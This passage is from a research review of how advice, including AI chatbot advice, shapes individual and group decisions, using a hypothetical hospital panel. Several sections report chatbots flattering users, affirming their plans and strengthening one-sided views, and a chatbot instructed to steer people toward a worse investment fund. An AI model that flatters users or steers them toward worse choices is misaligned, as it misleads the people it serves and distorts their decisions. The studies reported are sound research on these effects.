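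Three later experiments with 799 university students tested both arguments. In two of them, some pairs wrote down separate estimates before talking. On percentage questions, such as the share of households that own pets, individuals missed by 16.2 points on average, pairs who started talking at once by 15.3, and pairs who first wrote down their own estimates by 14.2. But both kinds of pair gave advice about the same weight, and across the three experiments pairs gave it almost exactly two thirds of the weight that individuals did. The pairs' greater confidence explained only about a tenth of this difference. People seem to know that pairs are more accurate than individuals, and to give advice less weight for that reason whether or not the second person has improved the estimate much.

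If larger groups follow the same rule, a group of N people will give one outside opinion a weight of

(individual weight / 0.5) × 1/(N + 1)

In the first of the three experiments the individual weight was 0.36, so a panel of three that had already agreed on an estimate would move 18 percent of the way toward an outsider's estimate, though this is an extrapolation because the experiments tested only pairs. Assuming it holds and people treat a chatbot like another person, if Anna, Ben and Carla each read the chatbot's answer before meeting and then average their estimates, the panel moves 36 percent of the way toward that answer. If they read it together after agreeing, the panel moves 18 percent. If only Anna reads it beforehand, the panel moves 12 percent when all three members have equal influence, but 26 percent when she has the 5/7 share from the averaging example. Advice that one influential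 member reads at home can therefore move a panel further than the same advice read aloud at the hearing.

### The fact that only one member knows

Besides an estimate, the chatbot may give Anna a fact that Ben and Carla don't have, which should help the group. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a simple example of how such facts can matter. Three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Everyone sees two facts against the suspect and one in favor, so all three vote guilty, and giving more weight to confident votes doesn't help. They can discover that the evidence favors the suspect by three to two only if they talk.

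The original hidden-profile experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), tested whether groups pool information that is split among their members. Students met in fours to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every student read everything, 83 percent of the groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two students read the same two. Together, the four students still had all the information, but only 18 percent of these groups chose A.

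The students knew that their descriptions might be incomplete and that others might have information they lacked. Stasser and Titus also gave half of these groups descriptions designed to split them between B and C, expecting the disagreement to bring out A's merits, but it did not. All seven groups that chose A happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start. After the discussions, students in these conditions remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but no more of its bad points, which other members could have told them.

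The result has held up. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when everyone had all the information. Professionals show the same bias in what they discuss. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians hypothetical cases to diagnose. The teams were more likely to discuss facts that all three had read, and brought them up earlier. Disagreement may help more than it did in the 1985 study. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates, and found that groups did better when their members began with different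 preferences.

A fact that only one person knows gets little attention partly because fewer people can bring it up. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it. If all three members know it, the chance that at least one of them will mention it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. If only Anna knows it, the chance is 30 percent. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and in a hidden profile most of the unshared facts support a different one. Finally, a group that stops talking once it agrees may never get to facts that would have come up later.

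Groups also repeat familiar facts. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people's failure to correct for this repetition, so a point can seem stronger when three colleagues have made it than when one has. Mentioning familiar facts may also bring a social reward, because group members tend to think better of a colleague who mentions something they recognize. People whose standing is already high have less need of that approval, so they bring up more of what only they know. According to *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, Stewart and Stasser found in 1995 that groups' written summaries also favored facts that were widely known beforehand.

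Once Anna mentions the fact, the others still have to believe it. Ben can check a shared fact against his own reading, but for an unshared one he has only Anna's word, and he judges it in light of the view he already holds. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, isolated this last step by having people judge alone. Each participant read partial information about some job candidates, then a transcript of a discussion in which every fact came out. When the partial information had pointed to the wrong candidate, most still missed the best one. This is why a panel may still choose badly even when its chair gets everyone to speak. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, encountered the same difficulty with an AI facilitator.

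These losses matter because the neglected facts are the ones that can improve a decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on shared information, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

The unshared facts in the experiments are true, so a group that ignores them is always worse off. But the chatbot may have miscounted the emergency operations, in which case the surgeon's patients are better off if Ben and Carla give Anna's figure little weight.

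### What an expert label changes

Groups share more information when their members know who knows what. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, Stasser and colleagues (1995) asked groups to solve a murder mystery in which some members knew more than others about particular suspects. Groups solved it more often when the researchers told them who those members were.

A label could help at each step. If the panel knows that Anna has extra information about complication rates, she has a reason to speak, and Ben has a reason to ask her. Her figure is also easier to believe, because the others know why she has it and they do not. But a label probably won't make the others share more. One experiment compared groups with an identified expert, an unidentified expert and no expert. The experts contributed more information, and more still when the group knew who they were, but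 there was no sign that they drew more out of their colleagues.

The way a group decides also affects how its members judge each other. In a group that must agree, members who mention shared information tend to seem more competent, but when one person decides and the rest only advise, the decision-maker tends to think more highly of those with unshared information. Anna's private fact may therefore help her reputation more on a panel where the chair decides than on one that seeks consensus. Claudia Toma and Fabrizio Butera found in 2009 that competing group members withheld what only they knew, though not what everyone knew. Labeling an expert may therefore do little good when the expert would rather keep an advantage.

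In the murder mystery, the people labeled as experts really did have more clues. The equivalent on the hospital panel would be to tell Ben and Carla that Anna had asked a chatbot about complication rates, and ideally to show them the answer. If they instead wrongly conclude that Anna herself is good with surgical statistics, they will ask her questions she can't answer without the chatbot and trust her on matters the chatbot never addressed.

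### Following an expert whom everyone can hear

Deferring too much to an expert can harm a group's decision as much as deferring too little. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017, *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*) put University of Edinburgh students on committees of seven or fifteen that voted on which of two boxes held a prize. Each member received a private clue that was right 65 percent of the time. On some committees, every member also saw the same expert opinion, which was right 70 percent of the time. Members could not talk. They voted 60 times, and after each vote they learned where the prize had been and how the votes had split.

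The expert was slightly more reliable than any one member but much less reliable than a majority. If fifteen people followed their own clues, the majority would be right 88.7 percent of the time. When the expert disagreed with a member's clue, the best strategy for all members of a fifteen-person committee to share was to stick with the clue about 97 percent of the time. Members did so 31 percent of the time, and they showed no clear move toward the best strategy over the 60 rounds.

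| | Seven members | Fifteen members |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy if all follow their own clue | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| Observed accuracy without the expert | 70.0% | 82.8% |
| Observed accuracy with the expert | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Decisions that matched the expert's opinion | 97.8% | 100% |

In the larger committees, good advice lowered accuracy by almost 13 points. These committees never overruled the expert, so their accuracy exactly matched the expert's. The result for seven-person committees is less clear. They did poorly without the expert, partly because members voted against their own clues about 15 percent of the time, and the difference between having an expert and not having one was not statistically significant.

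To find out why, Kawamura and Vlaseros varied the design with fifteen-person committees. The expert might have been influential simply because the opinion was always on the screen, so they conveyed the same information by telling members once that the prize would be in the blue box 70 percent of the time. When their private clue pointed to the other box, members now followed it 60 percent of the time, but the majority still chose the blue box in 92 percent of decisions. In another version, the expert's opinion was right only 60 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a private clue, and members mostly ignored it. Members were therefore responding to accuracy, and each judged 70 percent better than 65, which would have been correct for someone deciding alone.

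Most members did not see how much fifteen modest clues are worth together. At the end, some had to choose whether a computer should vote based on a single opinion that was right 70 percent of the time or on all fifteen private clues. On the committees that had the expert, 60 percent chose the expert's opinion. Members who answered this and a similar question correctly followed their own clue in 46 percent of the cases where it conflicted with the expert, compared with 21 percent for the rest. There were too few of these members to change the outcome, and few of them expected their colleagues to understand the value of combining the clues.

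A panel of three would lose less accuracy by following the expert. With clues that are right 65 percent of the time, its majority would be right 71.8 percent of the time, less than two points above an expert who is right 70 percent of the time. The experiment also used shared advice. If only one of the fifteen members had received the expert's opinion and voted on it, while the others kept to their clues, the committee's expected accuracy would have risen slightly, from 88.7 to 89.2 percent. Advice that is too influential when everyone has it can therefore be harmless when only one member has it, provided that the others do not follow that member.

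The ban on talking may also have made things worse than they would be in a meeting, where members could at least have discovered how many clues pointed the other way. *Why Do Committees Work?* reports an experiment in which members sent each other simple messages about their private signals before voting. They told the truth, expected the others to do so, and reached better decisions than theory had predicted. (Abstaining, as poorly informed voters do in the swing voter's curse, was not possible in Edinburgh either.)

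### Finding the best member

A group can avoid both mistakes if it knows how good each member is. Without that knowledge, people often go by confidence. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which two people made joint judgments about what they saw. Pairs of similar ability did better than their more able member would have done alone, but pairs of very different ability did worse.

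A simple model shows why. Let d be a person's sensitivity, meaning the average strength of the evidence they perceive divided by the noise in their perception. Suppose both partners report accurately how sure they feel, and the pair goes with whichever answer has more total confidence behind it. The pair's sensitivity is then

(d₁ + d₂)/√2

Two equally sensitive partners are together about 41 percent more sensitive than either one alone. But if one partner's sensitivity is less than about 41 percent of the other's, the pair does worse than the better partner. For example, if Anna alone would be right 90 percent of the time and Ben alone 60 percent, together they would be right 86 percent of the time. Ben would have to be right at least 70 percent of the time for the pair to do better than Anna alone.

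The problem is that the pair gives Ben's confidence as much weight as Anna's, although his judgment is noisier. If Ben also felt twice as sure as his evidence warranted, the pair's accuracy would fall to 79 percent, because he would have gained influence without learning anything. The same could happen with Anna if a chatbot made her more confident without making her more accurate.

*When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) reports that people identified experts better when they received accurate feedback on performance. The hospital panel gets little such feedback. The paper also reports that when people knew that decision power did not match performance, they thought the arrangement less fair and expected the group to do worse.

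### Juries and first majorities

Most groups choose the option that a majority of their members favored at the start. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel used jurors' later accounts to reconstruct the first ballots of real criminal juries, and found that the side with the initial majority won about nine times in ten. Minorities rarely persuaded the majority, and a single juror would have done so even less often.

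The groups of four in Stasser and Titus's experiment behaved in much the same way. In 25 of them, three members initially preferred one candidate and the fourth preferred another. The majority's candidate won in 24 of these groups and the lone member's in none, while the remaining group chose someone nobody had favored. When two members agreed and the other two each had a different favorite, the candidate with two supporters won 13 times out of 16. The participants were students with no defendant to judge and no standard of proof to apply, so these results are a rough guide at best.

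These figures suggest that private advice is most likely to change a verdict if a juror receives it before the first vote. One changed vote can reverse the majority on a panel of three, but on a jury of twelve it does so only if the jury is almost evenly split. A juror who receives the same advice after the first ballot, and is alone in believing it, will probably not change the verdict. The figures don't prove that discussion is pointless, because strong evidence of guilt will produce both a first-ballot majority for conviction and a final conviction even if the jurors listen carefully to each other.

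### Group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner compared the risks people accepted alone and in groups. In a typical item from such studies, an engineer with a secure job is offered a better-paid one at a new company that might fail. Participants state the lowest chance of the company's success at which they would advise taking the offer. They answer alone, discuss the case until they agree, and then answer alone again. Stoner's groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted on average before the discussion.

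Psychologists called this the risky shift. They later found that some groups became more cautious, and came to see both shifts as group polarization. Shifts toward risk still seem to be more common. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions*, which covers 33 articles, found an overall tendency toward riskier choices.

One explanation is that members bring each other new arguments. Stasser and Titus illustrate this with seven equally convincing arguments for option A and four for option B. Suppose all three members know the four arguments for B and the same four for A, and each also knows one argument for A that the others don't. Everyone starts out in favor of A, by five arguments to four. If they share everything, the count becomes seven to four and they all favor A more strongly. Now suppose all three know only one of the arguments for A, and each knows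 two more that the others don't. In this second case, called a hidden profile, everyone starts out in favor of B, by four to three, and sharing everything would reverse their view.

So unshared arguments can strengthen a group's initial preference or reverse it, and the experiments suggest that groups use them much more readily to strengthen it. In the experiment with presidential candidates, for example, support for A rose from 67 to 85 percent after discussion when everyone had full information. When the information was split to favor B, support for B rose from 61 to 75 percent. Discussion strengthened the initial preference in both cases, although B was a weaker candidate.

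### Ignored or over-followed

The advice Anna receives is unshared information, but it also resembles an expert's opinion, and the experiments on unshared information and on expertise lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the panel leans toward barring the surgeon, and the chatbot points out to Anna that the patients were unusually sick. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that she will mention this late or not at all, and that Ben and Carla will give it little weight if she does. The panel would then miss most of the benefit of the advice if it is right, but also avoid most of the harm if it is wrong.

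The expert experiments instead predict that Anna will have too much influence. If Ben and Carla have no firm view and Anna seems to know more than they do, they may follow her even when their combined judgment would be better than hers. The students in Edinburgh followed an expert in this way when the expert was only five percentage points more accurate than they were. They had been told the exact percentages, whereas Ben has to guess Anna's accuracy from how sure she sounds.

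Both predictions could also come true in the same meeting. Anna might never mention how the chatbot counted the emergency operations, or she might mention it once before the discussion moves on, while everyone still remembers at the vote how confident she was that the surgeon is safe. The panel would then adopt the chatbot's conclusion but lose the detail that would have let Carla find the mistake.

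## Experiments on how AI advice changes the person who receives it

The chatbot may change Anna's opinion of the surgeon, her confidence or the arguments she plans to make before she meets Ben and Carla. Researchers have recently measured such effects in thousands of people, but nearly all of those people decided alone, so the effect on a panel has to be partly inferred.

### Whether people follow the advice

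A chatbot can strongly shift people's choices toward either a better or a worse option. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two funds that tracked the same index. Once a participant had decided how much to invest, one fund paid more whatever the market did, although the choice looked like a trade-off because one fund charged less for each purchase and the other charged less at the end. Without advice, 63.7 percent of participants chose the better fund. Others first talked to an adviser whose job was to promote one of the funds, picked at random. The table shows how many of them chose the better fund.

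| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

People who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might earn a bonus from their choice, but not which fund would trigger it. They followed the advice just as readily. The human advisers were less persuasive than the chatbot. In a smaller trial with professional financial advisers, the difference was smaller but remained.

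Unlike ordinary chatbots, this one had instructions to promote the wrong answer. When the researchers simply asked it which fund was better, it was right 99 percent of the time. The 34.4 percent shows how persuasive a chatbot can be when it is wrong, but doesn't measure how often chatbots are wrong. Still, an ordinary chatbot that miscounted the emergency operations might defend its mistake just as fluently.

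Suppose three of these investors had to choose one fund by majority vote, and they made their mistakes independently. Without advice, the majority would choose the better fund 70 percent of the time. If one of them talked to the chatbot first, this would rise to 81 percent when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fall to 56 percent when it promoted the worse one. If all three talked to it first, the figures would be 96 and 27 percent. As in the jury calculations, unadvised colleagues reduce the effect of both good and bad advice.

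People can also trust a chatbot without its advice changing their decision much. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Those who discussed the decision with an AI found their adviser more trustworthy and more convincing than those who discussed it with a person did. Yet the average gift was £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice. Chance could explain these differences, but the experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect.

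The AI had little effect partly because it hardly pushed anyone. When it suggested an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, close to the human advisers' £36. When the researchers gave the same model the donation decision directly, it donated the full £97 in all 20 trials, but in conversation it went along with whatever the user seemed to want. Also, a gift to charity has no correct amount, whereas one of the two funds was better than the other. A chatbot might therefore influence Anna more on whether the complication rate is normal than on how much risk the hospital should accept, but neither experiment tested that comparison.

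How much people follow AI advice also depends on how expert they feel. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI. On the last two, the AI always recommended a sound option that differed from the person's own choice. The people who rated their financial skills highest accepted 38 percent of these recommendations, compared with 73 percent for everyone else.

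Those figures come from people whose AI had given advice every time. For another group, the AI had stayed silent on two of the earlier decisions. These participants had read that it would speak only when its input was likely to help, though the researchers actually chose the silences at random. In this group the self-rated experts accepted 53 percent of the later recommendations. The others accepted 68 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. So an occasional silence made the AI more persuasive to confident people without making its advice any better. (Silence may not deserve all the credit. In its place, the first group got two suggestions to switch to a particular good option, which may have irritated people who had already chosen well.)

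Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70 percent of the time. Participants made 50 predictions, such as whether someone in a US census earned more than $50,000, then saw the advice and answered again. Their first answers were right 64 percent of the time. On two of the three kinds of prediction, people with three advisers were slightly more accurate after seeing the advice than people with one (74 percent against 71 on income). Having five advisers did not improve accuracy further.

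It mattered more whether the advisers agreed. Participants whose first answer about income was right kept it 60 percent of the time when one of the three AIs agreed with them and the other two were wrong, but 21 percent of the time when all three were wrong. Following unanimous advisers is often sensible, since advisers who agree are usually more likely to be right. But these advisers were simple models that had all learned from the same 500 cases, and commercial chatbots also share some of their training data. Anna could tell the panel that three AIs agreed with her when all three had made the same mistake for the same reason.

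### How sure people become

If the chatbot makes Anna more accurate, she has good reason to feel more confident, but her confidence may rise by more than her accuracy. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. In the first study, people who used ChatGPT solved 13 problems on average and thought they had solved 16.5.

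People overrate themselves without AI too, so the second study included a group that worked without it to check whether AI caused this overconfidence. The ChatGPT users solved 13.3 problems and estimated 17.1, while the others solved 9.7 and estimated 13.6, so both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, also found no significant difference in how well people with and without AI predicted their scores on a final test, though both groups slightly underestimated them.

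So AI use doesn't seem to inflate overall confidence beyond accuracy, at least on tests like these. But Ben also needs Anna to sound surer when she is right than when she is wrong. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT users rated their confidence at 82 out of 100 for their right answers and 77 for their wrong ones. If Ben saw one right and one wrong answer from the same user and picked the one given with more confidence, he would be right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. He would learn very little from how sure such a person sounded. AI may not be the cause, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, the same measure was 70 percent with AI and 75 percent without, and the difference was not significant.

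The chatbot's confidence may also affect how confident Anna is in her own judgment. The review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, so it could still influence Anna at the hearing, where she won't have the chatbot. Immediate feedback weakened the effect but did not remove it.

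*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who rejected an AI's advice on event-planning tasks gained confidence in themselves. The extra confidence they felt about a task they had just finished did not carry over to other tasks. If Anna dismissed the chatbot's answer, her weight of advice would be zero, but she could still enter the group's discussion more determined to bar the surgeon than if she had never asked.

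### Flattery and extreme views

Chatbots often agree with their users. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues found that 87 percent of AI advisers affirmed the user's plan, compared with 47 percent of human advisers. Almost none of either kind openly challenged it. If Ben leans toward clearing the surgeon and Carla toward barring them, each could come to the hearing with a chatbot's private endorsement of their view.

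*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on how such endorsements affect political views. In the first, people discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, one instructed to question them, or one given no special instructions. A fourth group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Across the experiments, the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones did the opposite. Chatbots without special instructions had no effect on attitudes, according to the summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

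The last of the three experiments separated the effects of praise and information. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) similarly found that when people used AI to read about ranked-choice voting, slanted information strongly affected their opinions and a flattering tone had a smaller effect. Anna might therefore discount the compliments and still be misled by the chatbot's selection of facts. She might not notice the slant either, since participants in the political experiments thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased.

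AI flattery can also harden people's positions in personal disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI that either took their side or did not. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports that people whose AI took their side were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make peace. The study compared two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether talking to an ordinary chatbot is worse than talking to nobody. The finding may still be relevant to a panel member who once quarreled with the surgeon.

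*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports the most direct test of whether AI drives people apart, and found that AI advice on balance brought choices closer together. John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans and tested them across 30 kinds of decision, from dividing money with a stranger to forecasting a company's earnings. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first talked with a chatbot for up to four minutes. Some talked with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

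The ordinary chatbot did flatter users, as about 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to it, 0.81 standard deviations apart compared with 1.03 among people who decided without AI. With the more flattering version, 77 percent of the considerations supported the user, and the gap was about the same as without AI, so the extra flattery canceled the convergence but did not push people further apart.

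Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had wrongly predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap, though the survey had asked them about flattery just beforehand, which may have encouraged that answer. The decisions in the experiment were mostly economic, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may have a larger effect on questions tied to people's identity, such as the political ones.

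In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find a hidden rule and compared AI feedback that confirmed their guesses with feedback that could disprove them. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that AI use may heighten confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that fits what one already believes. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of repeated exchanges in which a chatbot agrees with a user's idea, then agrees again when the user returns with a bolder version. In the model, even a perfectly rational user can gradually come to hold a false belief this way. The model shows how this could happen, but not how often it happens to real people in long conversations with a chatbot.

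### From individuals to a panel

The usual argument that AI will polarize groups is roughly that panel members start with different leanings, and each asks a chatbot, which supports that member's leaning. Members would then arrive further apart and more certain, making it harder for the panel to agree.

The experiments support the claim that chatbots favor their users' leanings. They give much less support to the claim that this moves people apart. A little arithmetic shows why the second doesn't follow from the first. Suppose two members each move toward the advice they receive, with the same weight of advice, w. The gap between them is then

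gap after advice = (1 − w) × gap before + w × gap between the two pieces of advice

Advice therefore pushes two people who give it equal weight further apart only if the two pieces of advice differ by more than their first estimates did. Say Ben puts the chance that the surgeon is safe at 50 percent and Carla puts it at 30, and each has a weight of advice of 0.4. If the chatbot flatters them by telling Ben 60 and Carla 45, they end up at 54 and 36. Both of the chatbot's answers are slanted, but the gap between Ben and Carla shrinks from 20 points to 18. If it tells Ben 80 and Carla 10, they end up at 62 and 22, and the gap doubles to 40 points.

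Ordinary chatbots seem to behave more like the first case, because they still raise some points on the other side. A chatbot that supplied only one-sided facts would be closer to the second. So if members each consult an ordinary chatbot on a factual question, their views will probably not be further apart when the discussion starts, though they might be if each consults a very flattering chatbot on a political one. These findings come from people who never met, so we can only guess whether a difference produced by chatbots would survive an hour's discussion.

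Now suppose all three members ask the same chatbot, which doesn't flatter anyone and tells them all 80. If each gives its advice a weight of 0.4, Anna moves from 40 to 56, Ben from 50 to 62 and Carla from 30 to 50. The spread of their estimates shrinks from 20 points to 12, and their average rises from 40 to 56, so a panel that clears surgeons at 50 percent or above would now clear this one. The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann measured makes the narrower spread plausible, though their chatbot was not neutral. In their experiment, people also made somewhat smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. But if the chatbot had miscounted the emergency operations, the members would agree more closely and be wrong. Greubel and colleagues show that a chatbot can make individuals less accurate, but they did not test whether a group whose members had all followed it would notice the mistake.

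If only Anna asks, she moves to 56 while Ben stays at 50 and Carla at 30. The estimates now span 26 points instead of 20, even though the chatbot didn't flatter anyone. Private advice can widen a panel's disagreement simply because the others haven't received it. It could also narrow the disagreement if the chatbot pulled an outlier toward the rest. This is only arithmetic, since none of these experiments had an advised person deliberate with unadvised colleagues.

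Anna may also be surer of her 56 than she was of her 40. Participants in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann became more confident after talking to the chatbot, including on questions of taste or values where nobody could check the answer. In human pairs, the surer person tends to get more influence, so we might expect Anna to as well, but that depends on how she behaves once the others ask questions. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports this effect in people's closest relationships, which it studied over periods of up to three weeks. If something similar happens between colleagues, Anna may have less patience with Ben's objections after an evening with an agreeable chatbot. But her confidence may not last if he asks how the chatbot counted the emergency operations and she can't tell him.

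## Experiments that give AI to only one member

Very few researchers have given an AI system to only one member of a group. The most direct experiment comes from Shanghai, where pairs of students wrote press releases together. In other experiments, from South Korea and the United States, AI helped the least powerful person in a meeting or one side of a political argument. Unlike the studies of lone users, these experiments include colleagues who can question or ignore the person with the AI. But no group worked on a question with a correct answer, so the experiments are better evidence of how a group behaves than of whether it decides well.

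### One chatbot between two people

*Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (2025) reports an experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 120 students in 60 random pairs. Each pair had up to 45 minutes to write a 700-character press release about an invented product. Every pair first wrote about an electric bicycle without AI, then about augmented-reality glasses. For the second task, one randomly chosen member in each of 40 pairs could use Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, and both members could use it in the other 20 pairs. The partners talked face to face. Marketing professionals, who did not know which texts involved AI, graded the press releases from 1 to 7.

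| | Neither had Kimi (first task) | One had Kimi | Both had Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 7 | 4.98 | 5.65 | 5.25 |
| Minutes taken | 30.5 | 10.0 | 15.2 |
| Difference between the partners' speech | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.510 |

Pairs with one Kimi wrote better press releases than pairs with two, and took a third less time. This is the only clean comparison in the table, because pairs were randomly assigned one chatbot or two. The two sets of pairs had also scored about the same, 4.96 and 5.03, on the first task, a press release for a bicycle written without AI. The no-AI column comes from that task, so any comparison with it mixes the effect of Kimi with the effects of practice and a different product. Practice alone may explain some of the drop from 30 minutes to 10.

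The 0.40-point gap in quality between pairs with one Kimi and pairs with two is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. But with only 60 pairs, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 points. Forty percent of the pairs with one Kimi included somebody with marketing experience, against 20 percent of the pairs with two, but the gap stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for this.

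Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) did not find the same advantage in a larger and older experiment at Tsinghua University, reported in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*. They assigned 122 teams of three to five people to work without AI, with one ChatGPT access point for the whole team, or with one for each member. The teams wrote career articles for students and a digital strategy for a retail chain. On a ten-point scale, judges scored the teams without AI at 5.59 on average, those with one access point at 5.99 and those with several at 5.97. The teams without AI did the same tasks as the others, so the benefit of AI is easier to trust than in the Shanghai experiment. But extra access points did not raise the average score, and AI did not significantly shorten the work.

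The Tsinghua teams could share their single access point, whereas in Shanghai it belonged to one person, so the two results don't strictly conflict. A group probably loses little by having one AI instead of several, at least for writing, but it's less clear whether it gains anything. Li and colleagues also found that teams with several access points were more likely to do either very well or very badly. That might matter to a hospital even if the average stayed the same, because one terrible decision about a surgeon can do more harm than an unusually good one can offset.

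### Why one might be better than two

The Shanghai researchers attribute the better press releases partly to what they call cognitive diversity, meaning differences in the partners' information and perspectives. To measure it, they transcribed each conversation and joined up everything each partner had said. A program then turned each person's speech into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If u and v are the two vectors, scaled to length 1, then

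difference between partners = 1 − u · v

The result is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge. Partners who both had Kimi scored 0.510, so they sounded more alike than partners with one Kimi, who scored 0.631. Pairs without AI scored 0.609, which was not significantly different from the score with one Kimi. So partners with one chatbot were about as different from each other as partners with none, and adding a second chatbot seems to have made them more alike. That is unsurprising if both partners were reading the same model's answers to similar requests.

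Pairs whose speech differed more also tended to write better texts. In the researchers' statistical model, this link accounts for about 0.28 of the 0.40-point gap. But the researchers could not randomly assign how much partners' speech differed, so something else may have caused both the differences and the better writing. The measure also picks up differences in role. If one partner reads out Kimi's suggestions while the other asks for changes, their speech will differ even if they agree about everything.

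Pairs with one Kimi also had more disagreement and tension. Such negative reactions made up a share of their conversation about 2.8 percentage points larger than in pairs with two, a sizable difference given that the share had been less than 3 percent on the first task. The researchers suggest that disagreement improved the text by bringing out more perspectives. A simpler possibility is that the partner without Kimi worked as an editor, reading each draft the other had requested. When both partners had the chatbot, they may have had two drafts to reconcile, which would also help explain the extra five minutes.

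Questions also became more one-sided. On the bicycle task, the partner who asked more questions asked about 1.3 for every one from the other when neither had Kimi, roughly three when one had it, and about 1.6 when both did. The researchers think the partner without Kimi was asking and the partner with it was answering. The ratio cannot confirm this, because it divides the larger count by the smaller regardless of which partner asked more.

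They also conclude that one-sided questioning made the pairs faster, but shorter conversations could also have made the questioning look more one-sided, because they contain fewer questions and small numbers are more likely to split unevenly by chance. If each question were equally likely to come from either partner, the average ratio would be about 1.4 in conversations with 30 questions and 1.9 in conversations with 10. Chance could explain some of the change, though probably not all of it.

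These pairs worked face to face, so, unlike in Anna's panel, the partner without Kimi could easily see who had it and ask what it had written. Earlier experiments on expertise found that people use a colleague's knowledge better when they know who has it. If the partner with Kimi had prepared at home and presented its draft as their own, the other might have asked fewer questions or directed them to the wrong source. The Shanghai result is therefore evidence about unequal access that everyone knows about, and only indirect evidence about private advice.

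### One junior against three seniors

The students in Shanghai were equals, but on a hospital panel the person with the chatbot might be the most junior member and reluctant to contradict the others. Researchers at South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology tested two ways for an AI to help someone in that position. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 groups, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers 24.

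Each group of four spent 20 minutes in an online chat choosing an employee to promote or a contractor to hire. The researchers randomly assigned three members to be seniors and one to be the junior. They told the seniors to protect the company's stability, which favored a safe option, and told the junior to make an impression with a bold choice. The junior therefore started out in the minority, and had a reason to keep quiet because the seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Everyone received the same pay in the end.

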